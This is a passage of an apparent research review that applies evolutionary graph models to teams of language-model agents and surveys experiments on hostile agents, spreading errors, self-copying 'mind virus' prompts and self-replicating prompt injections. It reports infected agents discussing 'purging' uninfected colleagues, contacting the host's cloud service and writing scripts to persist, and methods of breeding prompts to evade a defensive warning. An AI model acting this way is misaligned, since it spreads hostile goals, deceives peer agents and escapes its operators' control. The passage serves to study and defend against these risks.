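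The effect of the star depended on the migration rate, the share of cells exchanged at each transfer. At 20% and 30%, the mutant spread more slowly through the star than through the complete graph. At 1% and 10%, the two showed no detectable difference. At 0.01% and 0.001%, the mutant was more common in the star at first, but this difference had disappeared by the fifth or sixth day. The researchers chose which days to compare partly based on where the fitted curves crossed, which weakens the evidence at 0.001% (p = 0.02) more than at 0.01% (p = 0.0002).

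The direction of exchange also mattered. At a migration rate of 0.001%, a star whose outer cultures sent more cells to the centre than they received from it was ahead of the complete graph on day 9, but stars with balanced or mostly outward exchange were not. In a further test with cultures a hundred times smaller, the inward star's lead was larger and lasted about 30 generations. About 1% of the cells migrated in that test. The inward star had shown no significant lead at that rate in large cultures, so the percentage alone does not determine the result.

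Chakraborty and colleagues think the lead arose because the mutant was less likely to die out by chance. When migration is slow, the mutant can become common in its first culture before it spreads to others, and the star then concentrates the migrants in the centre. In their simulations, the star was most likely to help when about one mutant per generation crossed each link.

### Rare exchange between groups

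Anne-Florence Bitbol's research group has developed models for networks with a group at each node. The first, in *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations* (Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol, 2020), makes migration independent of birth and death and assumes it is so rare that one type fills a group before the next migrant arrives. Every group is then either all mutant or all resident when a migrant leaves it, and takeover has two stages. The mutant first has to fill its own group, and then migrants convert whole groups from one type to the other.

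Suppose ten teams of ten agents each follow the standard Moran process internally, with r = 1.1. A copy of the new behaviour that enters an ordinary team takes it over with probability 0.148. A copy of the usual behaviour that enters a converted team takes it over with probability 0.063. At the level of teams, the new behaviour therefore has a relative fitness of 0.148/0.063, or 2.36. For groups of N members, this ratio is r^(N−1), so grouping magnifies small advantages. With a hundred agents per team, the ratio would exceed 12,000 and one converted team would almost always convert the rest.

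In a star of groups, the outcome also depends on the balance of migration:

**α = migration rate from an outer group to the centre / migration rate from the centre to an outer group**

If α = 1, every group sends out as much as it takes in, and mutants have the same chance of takeover on the star as on the complete graph. If α is below 1, the star suppresses selection. If α is above 1, the star can amplify selection, because most mutants start in an outer group, and an outer group they have taken over is then more likely to send its type to the centre than to receive the centre's type.

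Marrec and colleagues showed that this ratio also explains why the star's effect reverses when the copying rule changes. With one individual per node, Birth-death updating on a star of ten nodes corresponds to α = 9 and death-Birth updating to α = 1/9. If developers cannot tell which rule a system follows, they could measure how much passes in each direction.

The balance between inflow and outflow matters on other graphs as well. Marrec and colleagues found that migration around a ring can be faster clockwise than anticlockwise without changing the chance of takeover, since each group still receives as much as it sends. Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol (2024) found in *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* that unequal migration rates in the two directions along a line suppress selection, whichever direction is faster. The groups at the two ends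 have only one neighbour each, so their inflow and outflow differ. A chain of teams that mostly pass work forwards would suppress selection, and a link from the last team back to the first could remove the effect.

Suppression also affects useful changes. Servajean and colleagues followed populations through a long series of mutations. Populations in suppressing structures usually reached a better first stopping point but took longer to get there. Their average long-run fitness was lower because selection removed harmful mutations less reliably.

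### Frequent exchange between groups

Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, modelled groups that repeatedly grow, exchange members and shrink back to their starting size. They proved that when migration is frequent, no graph amplifies selection, meaning that a randomly placed advantageous mutant is never more likely to take over than it would be in a single well-mixed population. Its chance is the same on graphs where every group's inflow of migrants equals its outflow, and lower on all others. The proof assumes that the groups are large and that the mutant's advantage is small but still well above 1 divided by the group size.

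A short calculation shows why. Let w be the mutant's advantage over one round and pᵢ the chance that a mutant in group i founds a surviving lineage.

1. A mutant's lineage survives if at least one of its copies in the next round founds a surviving lineage. For small chances, this probability is the expected sum of the copies' chances, minus half the square of that sum to correct for double counting.
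2. Without any advantage, migration would only move copies around. Each group receives a full set of members every round, so when we add up the equations for all groups, the migration terms cancel.
3. What remains is the gain from the advantage, which has to balance the correction: w × (average of p) = ½ × (average of p²).

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The average chance of takeover is therefore at most 2w, its value in a well-mixed population, and it equals 2w only if the chance is the same whichever group the mutant starts in. Unequal exchange makes some groups better starting points than others, and the poor ones lower the average by more than the good ones raise it. On the star, a mutant that starts in an outer group has α times the chance of one that starts in the centre.

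The table gives results from both models for a star of ten groups. The rare-migration column assumes ten members per group and r = 1.1, and the frequent-migration column assumes large groups and a small advantage. Each figure is the chance of takeover divided by its value under balanced exchange.

| Direction of exchange | α | Rare migration | Frequent migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly towards the centre | 9 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
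| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly away from the centre | 1/9 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The same inward star amplifies selection when migration is rare and slightly suppresses it when migration is frequent. With frequent migration, mutants leave before their type has taken over the first group, so the star loses the amplification that comes from whole groups converting one another. Even with rare migration, the star amplifies only slight advantages, around one in a thousand per round in Abbara and Bitbol's example with a thousand individuals per group. With a much larger advantage, a mutant type that fills one group is almost certain to take over anyway.

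A lower chance of takeover does not always give people more time to respond. Abbara and Bitbol found that takeovers on a star can be faster than in a well-mixed population when migration is frequent and unequal, whereas with one individual per node, takeovers were much slower on the star than on the complete graph.

Alexandre, Loverdo and Bitbol (2026), in *Hydrodynamic flow in the gut hinders the fixation of beneficial mutants*, found a similar combination in a model of bacteria carried by the flow in the gut. Stronger flow made takeover less likely on average, but the mutants that survived the early stage spread faster. The chance of takeover depended heavily on where the mutant first appeared. In one example, a mutant with a 10% advantage took over with probability 0.25 if it appeared at the upstream end, compared with 0.09 in a well-mixed population. In a chain of teams, the first team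 would likewise need the closest monitoring.

These results assume that a mutant has the same advantage in every group. Fruet, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations*, let the advantage vary between groups and found that differences between environments can amplify selection and speed up takeover even when migration is frequent. The advantage of a behaviour often varies between teams of agents too. For example, cheating on tests helps only in teams whose tests can be cheated.

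The timing of exchange can matter even if the average rate stays the same. In *Effects of Periodic Migration on Selection in Subdivided Populations*, Masoumi, Kaveh and Ejtehadi (2026) modelled two large groups, with a mutant that did better than the residents in one and worse in the other. Migration that rose and fell generally moved the mutant's long-run share closer to one half than steady migration did. The effect was strongest when migration in the two directions peaked at opposite times, and unequal migration rates increased it further. Teams that exchange notes in batches may therefore differ from teams that exchange the same number continuously.

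### Where theory and experiment disagree

In the models, as in the 2023 experiment, inward exchange at a low rate is the most favourable case for a star. The models do not explain why the balanced star was ahead. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, simulated the experiment with its actual numbers of ten million cells per culture after each transfer and ten thousand initial mutants. The mutant took over in every run on every network, so no graph could amplify or suppress selection in the usual sense. Chakraborty and colleagues had used "amplification" to mean faster spread, reasoning that a more common mutant is more likely to take over in the end.

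The simulations did not reproduce the faster spread either. When migration was rare, a mutant that started in an outer culture of the star filled that culture, then the centre, then the other two outer cultures. On the complete graph, it could spread from the first culture to all three others at once. The star would be faster from this starting point only if an outer culture sent cells to the centre at more than three times the rate between any two cultures on the complete graph. Abbara and colleagues concluded that something outside their model had affected the experiment.

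Chance loss is also a doubtful explanation at these population sizes. Even the lowest migration rate moved about 100 cells at each transfer. Once the first culture was mostly mutant, most of those cells would have been mutants with a sizeable advantage, and it is very unlikely that all of them would have died out. Chance loss is more plausible in the test with smaller cultures, although that test moved about a thousand cells at a time.

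A follow-up experiment, *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Chakraborty and Kassen, 2026), let new mutations arise anywhere in the network. It followed 64 four-culture networks for about 100 generations. In the stars, three times as much migration went towards the centre as away from it. The stars adapted up to 1.5 times as fast as the fully connected networks when populations were small, but there was no difference when populations were large. Migration rate had no detectable effect at either population size, although it had been decisive in the earlier experiment.

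The evidence for faster adaptation is modest. The difference was significant for bacterial density (p < 0.01), but not quite for growth rate (p = 0.06). One journal reviewer objected that the effect was weak, appeared at only one population size and rested on eight replicates per treatment, some of them possible outliers. In their published reply, Chakraborty and Kassen reported that the result held without the outliers. They also conceded that a lower risk of losing beneficial mutations by chance probably cannot explain the result alone, and suggested that these mutations compete with one another less in a star.

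Both experiments measured the speed of spread or adaptation, so neither directly tests the predicted chances of takeover. Abbara and colleagues proposed an experiment that would test them. It uses five cultures, each with about 100 cells after every transfer. One culture is entirely mutant at the start, and the mutant has an advantage of 1% per round. In the star, migration out of the centre is ten times as strong as migration into it. The model predicts that the mutant will take over 38% of stars and 86% of fully connected networks. For stars, it predicts 96% if the mutant starts in the centre and 23% if it starts in an outer culture. Sixteen replicates of each network should be enough to detect the lower takeover rate in stars, but each replicate could need up to 1,000 transfers, which would take about 100 days with a robot that makes ten a day.

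In any network with a group at each node, the rate and direction of exchange matter as much as the shape of the graph. A developer with ten teams of ten agents in a star would need to log how often behaviour crosses between teams, and in which direction. Under Servajean and colleagues' strict definition, exchange is rare only if far fewer than one in 90 acts of copying in the busiest team bring in behaviour from outside. For teams of a hundred, the share must be far below one in 9,900. Teams that read one another's notes every day would probably exceed this limit, and the results for frequent exchange would then be the better guide.

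## Experiments with errors and faulty agents on fixed graphs

In experiments with language-model agents, researchers usually fix the graph, make one agent wrong or hostile, let the team communicate for a few rounds, and measure how much its answers get worse. They rarely measure the chance of takeover. Stars and hierarchies are the most resilient teams in some experiments and the most fragile in others. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in where the fault starts, whether the agent at the centre checks the others' work, and how much the agents send and read.

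### Where the fault starts

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, compared five graphs of six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date. In each round, every agent read its neighbours' latest answers and reasons, then rewrote its own. One agent had instructions to argue for wrong answers. The experiment measured the average accuracy of the other five after ten rounds, on 153 true-or-false statements, 127 commonsense questions and 113 maths problems. The star graph did worst on the statements, where accuracy fell from 95.0% to 66.8%.

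However, the network measures that Yu and colleagues published for this star match a hub whose five outer agents are also linked in a ring, with the attacker at the hub. The measures also indicate that the attacker was at the end of the chain and at the root of the tree, so its position changed along with the graph.

| Graph of six agents | Attacker's links | Attacker's degree ÷ sum of degrees | Statements, before and after | Commonsense, after | Maths, after |
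|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, attacker at the end | 1 | 0.10 | 93.5% → 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Complete graph | 5 | 0.17 | 94.1% → 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |
| Ring | 2 | 0.17 | 93.9% → 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Tree, attacker at the root | 2 | 0.20 | 93.9% → 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Star with outer ring, attacker at the hub | 5 | 0.25 | 95.0% → 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |

The third column gives the chance that a neutral mutant starting at the attacker's position takes over the graph under death-Birth updating. The agents read before they rewrote, so this copying rule fits them better than Birth-death does. Apart from the tie between the ring and the complete graph, the column ranks the graphs in the same order as the final accuracy on statements and on commonsense questions. Birth-death updating would predict the reverse order, with the end of the chain as the most dangerous position and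 the hub as the least. The match is only suggestive, because there were only five graphs and the attacker had standing instructions to mislead, whereas a neutral mutant can be overwritten like any other node.

On the maths problems, the graphs no longer rank in the same order, and the final results for all five are within three percentage points of one another. Agents can work out a sum for themselves, so they depend less on what their neighbours report. Stereotyped claims hardly spread, and normal agents identify them correctly at least 99.6% of the time on every graph.

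Yu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that networks are safer when agents are further from the attacker on average. They state the opposite in a heading in their discussion, but their data support the abstract. One agent was next to the attacker in the ring and five links away in the chain, and its accuracy was about ten points lower in the ring. Distance cannot explain the gap between the star and the complete graph, because every agent is next to the attacker in both. The number of honest neighbours might explain it, since an outer agent in this star hears from the attacker and two honest agents, while an agent in the complete graph hears from the attacker and four honest ones.

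### Hubs in the experiments of 2026

Later work with stronger models also found that hubs spread errors. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, with 100 runs per condition. The paper's amplification factor is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first. The table gives the results under attack, with no defence.

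| Graph | Accuracy | False claims | Amplification factor | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 84.2% | 9.1% | 1.18 | 2.1 |
| Complete graph | 80.8% | 12.6% | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free graph | 79.5% | 13.9% | 1.45 | 5.6 |

The ring limited the spread of errors much better than the other graphs. The difference between the complete and scale-free graphs is small, and a graph of six nodes can hardly have the few large hubs that define a scale-free network. The three models differed in accuracy, from 78% for GPT-5.3 to 92% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result could depend on which model occupied the hub. The amplification factor without an attack is 0.94 in one of the paper's tables and 1.00 in another, so small differences between the paper's figures deserve little weight.

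Agents can also create hubs themselves. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, started with four unlinked agents and let the network grow for 100 steps. At each step, a control program proposed pairs of agents. One agent in each pair wrote a message to the other, and the receiver decided how many tokens, how many rounds and how much reasoning to give the link. The experiment's design partly produced the hubs, because the program more often proposed agents of the type that had already communicated most.

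Stronger models usually became more central. GPT-4.1, for example, gained more influence than GPT-4.1 mini. But the role in an agent's prompt could matter more than the strength of its model. Agents told to explain answers became more central than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on the stronger of two Gemini models. When a team chooses its own links, persuasive agents may therefore become more central than careful ones.

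Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions. False claims from central agents spread faster and reached a larger share of the network, while those from outer agents often stayed contained. Correct evidence also spread further when it came from central agents. Central and outer agents tended to differ in model or role, so position may not explain the whole difference. Weakening the central type's links to the other type modestly improved the answers when the central type was the less reliable one, but made them worse when it was the more reliable one.

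A hostile hub can also destroy trust without passing on any false facts. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents played a Stag Hunt, in which each player chooses "stag" or "hare". Stag pays 10 if all four choose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always pays 3. Before choosing, each agent sent one word. The hostile agent always announced "stag" and then chose hare, so the group could never win the larger prize. The players ran on four different open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and played 20 games of five rounds in each condition.

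| Who sees whose word | Hostile agent | Others who chose stag | Their average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | any player | 50% | 1.5 |
| Star | an outer agent | 28% | 2.2 |
| Star | the hub | 13% | 2.6 |

Moving the hostile agent to the hub halved the other agents' willingness to cooperate. But they also earned more, because cooperation was futile and those that gave up sooner lost less. The experiment measures how quickly trust collapses, and a fast collapse is useful if the distrusted agent really is hostile.

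The gap between the star and the open network may be due more to the prompt than to the hostile agent. With no hostile agent present, El Mir and colleagues found that agents chose stag 24% of the time when told they would see only the hub's word, and 88% of the time when the same restriction applied but the prompt didn't mention it. The second prompt also left out the number of players, which may matter too, because when agents could see every word, the group succeeded in 70% of rounds under the first prompt and 100% under the second. A graph can therefore affect agents through what they are told about it as well as through the messages it carries.

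### Whether anyone checks the work

The chain was the safest graph in NetSafe, but *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found it the most fragile. The study tested six existing systems of two to five agents, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on coding, maths, translation and text evaluation. The researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems where agents exchange messages both ways, and 23.7% in chains.

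The two experiments measured different things. In NetSafe, every agent answered every question, and an agent far from the attacker could keep its own answer. In Huang and colleagues' chains, each agent did one stage of the work and only the final product counted. If the coder made a mistake, later agents had no independent version of the code to compare it with. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an error planted in the first agent's instructions advanced through chain workflows one agent at a time, so a chain can delay an error that still reaches the last agent.

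In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a debater or a solver, and another agent, such as a judge or a critic, produced the final result. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of these systems to this higher-level agent, which saw several answers to the same task. Their results therefore don't show how a hierarchy performs when its leader is faulty. The comparison also covers only two systems of each kind, with different prompts and numbers of agents. Planted errors sometimes improved performance, by up to 12.1% on text evaluation in one debate system running on GPT-3.5.

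Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found nearly the opposite ranking when the agents worked normally but their messages failed. They ran more than 29,000 trials across 100 tasks, three model configurations and three kinds of team. In 15,882 of them, they disrupted a message, for example by dropping, delaying or damaging it. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

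Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from the step where evidence is passed to the agent that verifies the work or decides. When that message was lost, the flat teams' success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others'. When requests for action or tool results were lost, the difference was less than 0.7 points. In a flat team, the deciding agent could often get the evidence by another route, but in a hierarchy it could not. The judges in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies did have several sources, which may explain why those teams coped so well.

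Zhou and colleagues also found that switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5%. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning, because the rest of the message still looked valid.

### How much a checking centre helps

The most quoted figures for the benefit of a centre come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google-led study by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, prompts and total token budget the same throughout. They tracked the errors that agents made on their own, without planting any faults.

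| Kind of team | How it combines work | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | joins the outputs without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | all agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | orchestrator plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | orchestrator checks the workers' outputs | 4.4 | 46.3% |

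These numbers are estimates, based on logs of the agents' tokens, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The average success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents and centralised teams 1.01 times as often. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.66).

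*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives an upper limit on the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. If n agents each do a separate part of a task and each fails with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is at most np, so the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents per team, so under these assumptions the figure of 17.2 could not be a ratio of failure rates.

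By the same reasoning, if each of the nine workers in the ten-agent system makes a mistake 2% of the time, 16.6% of projects contain at least one mistake. If the orchestrator catches 80% of mistakes, the share falls to 3.5%. This assumes errors are independent and the orchestrator adds none of its own. Kim and colleagues found fewer errors of some kinds in centralised teams. For example, in 8.3% of cases, agents in these teams left out information the team had already established, compared with 24.1% in independent teams.

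A central agent that checks badly removes much of this benefit. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* compared three attacks on its six-agent teams. One compromised agent gave an amplification factor of 1.28, and two coordinated ones gave 1.12. Biasing the verifier towards accepting false claims gave 1.45, and the rate of false claims rose from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 851 records of agent teams at work and found that verification failures were the characteristic problem of centralised teams. Liu and colleagues suggest that the central agent's standard for accepting work gradually drifts from what its workers are doing.

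### How much agents send and read

More links usually mean more messages, and few of these experiments separate their effects. In NetSafe, every link carried a full answer in each direction in every round, so the six agents exchanged 10 answers per round on the chain, 20 on the star with its outer ring and 30 on the complete graph. The attacker sent one answer per round on the chain and five on the other two graphs. The gap between the graphs might have been smaller if the attacker had divided a fixed amount of text among its neighbours, as in the sender budgets of Niu and colleagues.

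Extra links also help honest agents correct faulty ones. When the attacker in NetSafe promoted stereotypes, the other agents gradually persuaded it to drop some of them. The attacker's accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% on the complete graph but never exceeded 10.9% on the tree. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Useful corrections did not spread when there were too few links, and errors spread easily when there were too many. The paper recommends many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which requires knowing in advance which agents are accurate.

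Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of volume by giving every team the same total number of tokens. However, centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so they had fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. That may be why their checking did not raise the average success rate. The same orchestrator might look more useful with more tokens.

The table sets out the conditions behind the conflicting results for stars and hierarchies.

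| Experiment | Where the fault starts | What the centre does | Result for the star or hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | at the hub | spreads wrong answers | worst of five graphs on two of three tasks |
| El Mir and colleagues | at the hub or an outer agent | passes on one word | least cooperation when the hub is hostile |
| Huang and colleagues | in a worker | compares several answers | smallest loss |
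| Kim and colleagues | in any agent, by accident | checks workers' outputs | lowest error amplification of the four kinds of team |
| Zhou and colleagues | in a message | depends on a single route for evidence | almost no tasks completed when messages fail |

An orchestrator that compares independent answers from several workers can limit the damage from one faulty worker. The same graph gives little protection if the orchestrator is faulty or has only one source for each piece of evidence. To measure these effects separately, an experimenter could plant the same false claim in either the orchestrator or a worker in a ten-agent star, turn checking on or off, and limit each agent to a few messages or many. This would give eight conditions on the same graph.

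## Experiments with ideas and traits that agents pass on

A behaviour can take over a group only if the agents that adopt it also pass it on. The experiments with faulty agents seldom tested this, because the original faulty agent usually kept causing the problem. Other experiments follow ideas and traits from one agent to the next. Most of them use only one or two graphs, so they provide more evidence about the chance of transmission at each contact than about how the pattern of links affects spread.

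Attacks that copy themselves between agents date from 2024. They include the infectious pictures of Agent Smith and prompt infection, in which a malicious instruction makes each agent that reads it repeat it to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues extended this work to goals and beliefs that agents take up through ordinary conversation. They call a goal or belief a mind virus if the agents that adopt it pass it on.

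### Six agents and a bottleneck

The first experiment used six coding agents, one of which was prompted to promote one of four causes by direct message. The others took tasks from a common queue and worked in shared files, and each agent had 30 turns. Two of the causes, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI systems over people. To find effective prompts, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite them over about nine generations, and kept the versions that spread best.

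An agent counted as infected only if its private memory file clearly advocated the cause. At the end of a run, the agents were warned that the system was about to erase their context, and had one last turn to note what mattered to them. A judge model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. This measure is strict, but it can miss agents that keep poor notes. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 did not record the AI-welfare cause, apparently because of limited ability rather than resistance.

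The researchers compared two graphs. In the fully connected one, the starting agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest. The cause usually failed to spread beyond this intermediary, so adoption was low in the second graph.

Simple arithmetic predicts that the bottleneck will reduce spread. Suppose each contact with a carrier infects an agent with probability 0.5, and count only the shortest route to each agent. On the fully connected graph, the starting agent infects an average of 2.5 of the other five. With the bottleneck, it infects its one contact half the time, and that contact, if infected, infects an average of half the remaining four, for an overall average of 1.5 infections. A fall of this size would show only that infection is less likely over two steps than over one.

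The comparison also favoured the fully connected graph, because the researchers had selected the prompts for their success on it. In a later, different experiment, they selected for ideas that survived two steps, and some of those survived ten. An attacker who knew the links between agents might therefore be able to prepare an idea that would get through the bottleneck. The bottleneck also left another route open, because all the agents shared a workspace and an infected intermediary could write files that the others might read.

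Some infected agents went beyond persuasion. With the harmful causes, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined, much like the replacers in the section on copying rules. Agents that joined later also had these discussions among themselves. Seriously harmful actions were rarer. In the AI-supremacy runs, agents sent requests to the host's cloud service in one of 20 trials, but they much more often wrote scripts to make the cause persist.

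### The chance of infection at each meeting

A second experiment tested whether an idea could survive many steps from agent to agent. Each agent ran in its own isolated computer environment and had a memory file and an identity file, both of which it could rewrite. The system inserted the identity file into the agent's prompt whenever the agent woke. The researchers took this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Two agents could exchange messages for ten turns. The researchers then erased the conversation and paired the agents carrying the idea with new partners. These agents kept their files, so an idea could survive only if it was written there.

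Because the number of carriers could grow exponentially, the experiment used a fixed number of meetings at each step, divided evenly among the current carriers. The share of new partners who became carriers estimates p, the chance that one meeting passes the idea on. If each carrier meets n new agents, the invasion factor is np, so the number of carriers tends to grow when each meets more than 1/p new agents.

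The table gives results for ideas that called for a specific action, ranging from a minor nuisance to damage to the host computer.

| Carrier | Carrier did not pass the idea on | Partner did not take it up | Partner infected | Growth needs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1% | 38% | 61% | 1.6 meetings |
| Later agent, idea in the identity file | 23% | 22% | 55% | 1.8 meetings |
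| Later agent, idea only in other files | 68% | 14% | 17% | 5.9 meetings |

The gap between 55% and 17% arises mostly because carriers without the idea in their identity file rarely try to spread it. Among carriers that tried, about 71% succeeded if the idea was in the identity file and about 55% if it was elsewhere. But the agents chose where to store the idea, and 88% of those infected chose the identity file. Agents more willing to spread the idea may have been more likely to choose that file, so the figures do not show how far p would fall if developers made the file read-only.

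The chain supplies the p that an infection model needs, but it cannot show how linking the agents differently would change the spread, because every partner is new. In a team, two carriers may approach the same agent, and an agent that has refused an idea may hear it again. The graph would affect the calculation mainly by changing n, which is 1 for a worker and 9 for the orchestrator in the ten-agent star.

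### What makes agents resist

Susceptibility varied widely between models. In the coding team, the AI-supremacy cause spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In the chain, Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action instructions, and even the starting agent deleted them from its identity file and warned its partner. The model treated self-copying as harmful in itself, and attempts to breed harmless instructions that it would copy also failed. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible in the chain as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its resistance.

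The agents' circumstances also affected how ideas spread. Agents with an empty identity file picked up ideas more easily. Agents with tasks spread ideas less, mainly because carriers turned to leftover project files and did not pass the idea on. A ready-made personality did not reliably protect agents. When the prompt presented the conversation as part of a social network, agents trusted the messages less and infection fell substantially.

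The strongest protection was a short warning in the identity file that described mind viruses and told agents not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. The warning completely stopped infection with the action instructions. The researchers then used Haiku 4.5 to breed instructions specifically against the warning. In 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none spread beyond the first partner, and one infected that partner about 5% of the time.

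The warning protects agents without changing the links between them, so it should help on any graph. It worked because every successful idea the researchers found contained an explicit instruction to spread it, which is what the warning describes. They could not rule out that a subtler idea, or one that first persuades the agent to ignore its prompt, would still spread. Caution may also hinder collaboration, a trade-off described in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues. An agent that follows the warning literally might refuse an honest request to pass a security notice to its team.

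In many cases, warned agents also cured the agents that tried to infect them, by persuading them to rewrite their identity files. The new text could include advice to be sceptical of their own instructions and consult other agents. The warning had asked agents to help stop the spread, so the cures were not entirely spontaneous. As with the contagious cure in *Cowpox*, the resistance travelled over the same links as the infection, so cutting those links would also prevent cures. The experiment only paired agents, so it cannot show how many links would be best.

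### Posts, emails and shared files

Ideas that spread well in private conversation failed to spread on a simulated social network. The researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a network for AI agents, and filled it with posts that six agents had written. A new agent read an infectious post, and if it stored the idea, the researchers erased its context and let it post again. Extensive searches with Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found no idea that infected a second agent through such a repost, even when the action was harmless and the identity file was empty. Agents that read the posts were suspicious, and agents that had stored the idea mixed it with other themes on the network until little of it remained.

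The researchers had some success only when a conventional script did part of the copying. Running the script overwrote an agent's identity file with an exact copy of the idea. With Gemini 3 Flash, this hybrid completed one step in about 60% of attempts, but the researchers did not test it over several steps. It worked about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4 and not at all with Haiku 4.5.

The failure of the purely verbal version is limited evidence about large networks, because a post can reach far more agents than a conversation can. If a thousand agents read each carrier's posts, an idea needs to infect only slightly more than 0.1% of them to grow. The chain's search procedure tested each idea in three meetings per step, far too few to detect a rate that low.

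Other tests used the channels through which office software already connects agents. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that this system had found instructions that make an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the instructions into its output. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the copies appeared in emails, files, code comments and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools, and its examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of infections. The examples establish that an agent can create a link to whoever reads its output, but they don't measure p for the next reader or compare graphs.

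### Ideas that change as they spread

An idea can keep spreading after it has lost its original content. In chains of up to ten steps, Papadopoulos and colleagues asked infected agents questions designed to reveal the original cause and scored the answers. Some ideas stayed mostly intact, but for others the scores fell while the infection rate held steady. An appeal for AI rights became a custom of treating other agents as real and recording their existence, and a claim about American dominance became a note that agents depend on Linux servers.

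The idea changed because agents reworded it, usually into a more acceptable form, and merged it with the default text of their identity file, which included an instruction to be helpful. Ideas that included an instruction to copy the text exactly changed much less. Counting infected agents is therefore not enough to tell whether a harmful goal is spreading, because the agents at the end of a chain may be passing on something harmless.

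Copying errors can also make an idea more infectious. In 20-step runs, where only the identity file survived between meetings, all four action instructions lasted to the end. Two of them accumulated changes, and some altered versions infected new partners more often than the originals did. In Moran process terms, r can rise while a behaviour is spreading, so a developer who measured it only at the start could underestimate the risk.

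Many of the ideas were written in a peculiar style that mentioned consciousness, persistence and resonance. The style came largely from the model that wrote them, since texts that had not gone through selection used it about as often. Removing it weakened the harmful causes more than the harmless ones. Some ideas still spread well without it, so a monitor that searched for this language would miss them.

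### Traits carried by unrelated text

A monitor can at least read a mind virus, because the messages state it. Some traits, however, pass through text that seems unrelated to them. Researchers first found this in training and named it subliminal learning. A teacher model with a trait, such as a love of cats, answers unrelated questions, and a student model trained on the answers can acquire the trait. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the effect as occurring only sometimes.

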